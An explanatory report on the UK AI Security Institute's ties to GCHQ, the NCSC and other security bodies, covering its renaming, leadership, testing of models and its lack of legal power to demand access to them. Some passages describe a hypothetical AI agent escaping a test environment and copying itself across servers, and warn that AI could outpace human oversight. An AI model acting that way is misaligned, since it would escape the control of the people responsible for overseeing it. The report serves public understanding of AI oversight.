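When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, its researchers became the institute's first staff and Hogarth stayed on as chair. DSIT wrote of the advisory board only that it "will now advise the AI Safety Institute". The department did not name the board's members or say what they would advise on or how often.

The institute had a narrower job than the taskforce. It took over the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy teams kept the work on finding public sector uses for AI and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. A larger share of the work was therefore within the security officials' expertise. Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, presumably had a good deal to say about AI in the health service, but that was no longer the main work of the body she advised.

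In May 2024 Hogarth still named Keast-Butler and Collins as members, but no later official statement seems to name either. Two years later, the AI Security Institute's *About* page described a board of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio". This wording implies that the board still included someone from national security, possibly Keast-Butler, Collins, or someone who joined later.

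Job changes make it harder to guess which links lasted. Van Someren left his government post in March 2025 and Danielle George took over. She may have inherited his seat on the board if it came with the post, but not if the government had chosen him for his years in the technology business. The taskforce never explained why he was appointed. Of the three, only Keast-Butler still has the job she had in 2023, so she is perhaps the most likely to have stayed.

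The institute probably needed such advisers less as it grew from the taskforce's ten researchers. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, and some of its policy and operations staff came from the national security community.

### A new name and named partners

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change in the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter ten days later that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

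The change was smaller than the "reset" the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) called it. Misuse by criminals and attackers was already one of the institute's testing priorities in 2023, when the department said that both safety and security were in scope. In June 2026 the institute's research areas still included some subjects that fit the new name less well, such as AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

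The change in named partners was clearer. In 2023 DSIT had promised to draw on defence and security expertise without naming any organisation. According to SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the renamed institute would work with partners across government and build on the NCSC's expertise. DSIT also named the Home Office, which was to work jointly with the institute's new criminal misuse team.

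Another named partner was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, as the AI Now Institute noted when it criticised the renaming. Seventeen months earlier, in September 2023, Neil Lawrence had asked why the ministry was not doing this kind of work.

AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. That may be so, but the institute's job is to measure risks. Defence scientists could help it judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work, which wouldn't require putting the model into military service. An announced partnership is also weaker evidence of a working link than finished research would be.

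### The GCHQ official who ran the institute

The closest documented link is the appointment of Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, as the institute's interim director in the autumn of 2025. Transformer first reported the appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and the institute then confirmed it. Beaumont replaced Ollie Ilott, who had run the civil service side of the taskforce in 2023.

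Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. At GCHQ he oversaw efforts to understand threats from AI and to speed up its responsible use, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*. He had also led an AI research laboratory and held leadership roles during major terrorist incidents. As director he had authority over the institute's staff, which no advisory board member had.

Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". A move away from safety fits poorly with what the institute did next. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists among the institute's achievements a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, partly on whether AI systems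 behave as their makers intend, and an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

Beaumont also reported "multiple exercises and briefings with national security partners" and other parts of government. The sessions were meant to help officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He quoted the head of MI5 on the need to think ahead, but did not say which agencies had taken part. So the institute worked directly with security bodies in 2025, but the public cannot tell how much of that work involved GCHQ.

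He left in August 2026 and returned to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His time at the institute had much the same effect as a secondment, the civil service term for a temporary loan of staff, although none of these accounts calls it one. GCHQ regained an official who had spent most of a year watching researchers test the most advanced models and dealing with the companies that build them.

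No source attributes Beaumont's appointment to Keast-Butler's seat on the board, although she was director of GCHQ when he left the agency. GCHQ was an obvious place to look for a senior official who understood both AI and security, and the government could have found him there even if the board had never existed.

### From test results to incident planning

In April 2026 the institute's work reached businesses through the minister for security. The AI company Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general release but gave access to a small number of users, including the institute. Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* reported that the institute's testers judged Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

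Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, used that result in an open letter to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) argued that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were starting to do work that used to require them. Ministers learned what the model could do from the institute's test, but their knowledge of existing attackers could have come from GCHQ, the police or security companies.

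On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work with the NCSC and the institute on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The government expected that a major incident of this kind could spread faster and more widely than those it was used to handling. It was also considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether a cyber security bill then before Parliament should cover systems that escape human oversight.

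Neither body could do this alone. If an AI agent broke out of a company's test environment and started copying itself onto other organisations' servers, the NCSC would know how to help the victims, trace the intrusion and fix the security flaws. The institute's researchers study whether models can copy themselves and evade control, so they would be better placed to say what the agent might try next and whether its safeguards were likely to hold. If the two bodies had never discussed who calls whom, they would lose time working it out while the agent spread.

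The work was at an early stage in October, and the government had published no response plan, but it is the clearest current example of a GCHQ body and the institute working on the same problem. The announcement did not describe the work as started by the 2023 advisers.

### What each kind of link can carry

A board seat, a move between jobs, a research partnership and a joint emergency plan each let the two sides exchange different things. The government has not described these exchanges in detail, so the last two columns below are inferred from how such arrangements usually work.

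| Link | People or bodies involved | What they can exchange | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Senior security officials and the institute's leaders | Advice on priorities, introductions, early warnings | Members have other full-time jobs |
| Staff move | Beaumont, from GCHQ to the institute and back | Working knowledge and personal contacts | Much of it leaves with the person |
| Research partnership | The institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Test designs, data and results | Slow, and some results may have to stay secret |
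| Incident planning | The institute and the NCSC | Agreed duties, contacts and technical facts | Unproven until an exercise or a real emergency |

An advisory board is well suited to questions that a few senior people can settle in conversation, such as which attacks are worth testing for. Designing the tests requires people who can work with the researchers for weeks, which a staff transfer or research partnership makes possible.

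The agencies benefit too, because an official who runs the institute sees far more of private AI companies' progress than an adviser does from an occasional briefing. The companies may have asked the institute to keep some of this information confidential.

The links also depend on each other. An introduction made through the board could lead to a staff move, and people who have worked together tend to plan for emergencies more easily. But without minutes or an account from the people involved, nobody outside government can show that any of the later links began this way.

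### Who runs the institute, and where it sits

Henry de Zoete succeeded Beaumont as director. He was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the government's work to set up the institute, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at about the same time. He had been head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The institute's website now calls both men directors, and neither came to his present job from an intelligence agency.

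It is less clear who chairs the institute now. DSIT listed Hogarth's term as ending on 9 December 2025, yet the institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. Staff had updated the page in December or later, because it linked to a report the institute published that month. The government may have extended his term, but no more recent source confirms that he is still chair or names a replacement.

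On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. For personal reasons, she would give up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Despite her security title, she is not known as an intelligence official, and she led the governance team at OpenAI before joining government. Her vice-chair post also differs from the one Clifford held in 2023, which was on the advisory board.

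The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is newer than the institute and has a different purpose. Burnham's government created it in July 2026 to bring AI into public services and promote economic growth. These aims resemble those that DSIT's policy teams kept when the 2023 taskforce became an institute. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the new taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), named no security officials as advisers.

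In the same reorganisation, ministers moved responsibility for the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The government's *AI Security Institute* page lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office. The institute's own homepage still named DSIT in October, apparently because nobody had updated it.

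The move put the institute in the same department as the National Security Secretariat, which Collins was leading in March 2026. In 2023 he counted as an external adviser partly because he worked in the Cabinet Office and the taskforce was not part of it. The shared department makes the distinction between insiders and external advisers harder to apply to him, though it does not prove that the two teams work closely together.

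The institute's leaders can also reach the Prime Minister without a board. On 29 November its two directors wrote to Burnham about the possibility that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) judged that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They added that present safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

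This warning differs from the ones Hogarth used to justify the board, which were mainly about cyber and biological attacks. Researchers who build and test models are better placed to judge whether AI can improve itself, so Bengio's advice would probably be more useful here than Keast-Butler's. DSIT had already included self-improvement in the institute's plans in 2023, as one of the abilities that evaluations might track.

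### Doubts about access to models

The institute's biggest practical problem is that it cannot make a company hand over a model, and its growing ties with the security agencies do not solve this. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October the government had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models, so it is unclear whether the dispute with Anthropic was settled.

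Later that month, Taylor (2026) questioned whether the institute was still fit for purpose in a PoliticsHome article, *The UK's AI Security Institute*. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but thought it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has reason to avoid confronting them, as a regulator must.

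In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) also praised the institute for tests that found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and for bringing skilled researchers into government on lower salaries than companies paid. But they warned that its way of working was under threat because it had no legal power to demand access.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and the lack of a power to stop a release. The committee had its own reason to want a more accountable institute. In September it had complained to de Zoete that a meeting it requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee,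 2026). The government was reorganising its departments that summer and the institute was changing directors, which may explain part of the delay.

Narayan had said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he urged companies not to release systems they could not control. As of the committee's report, Britain had no law on frontier AI safety that would let the institute require companies to allow testing. GCHQ's knowledge of attackers can help the institute interpret a test, but only if the company agrees to the test.
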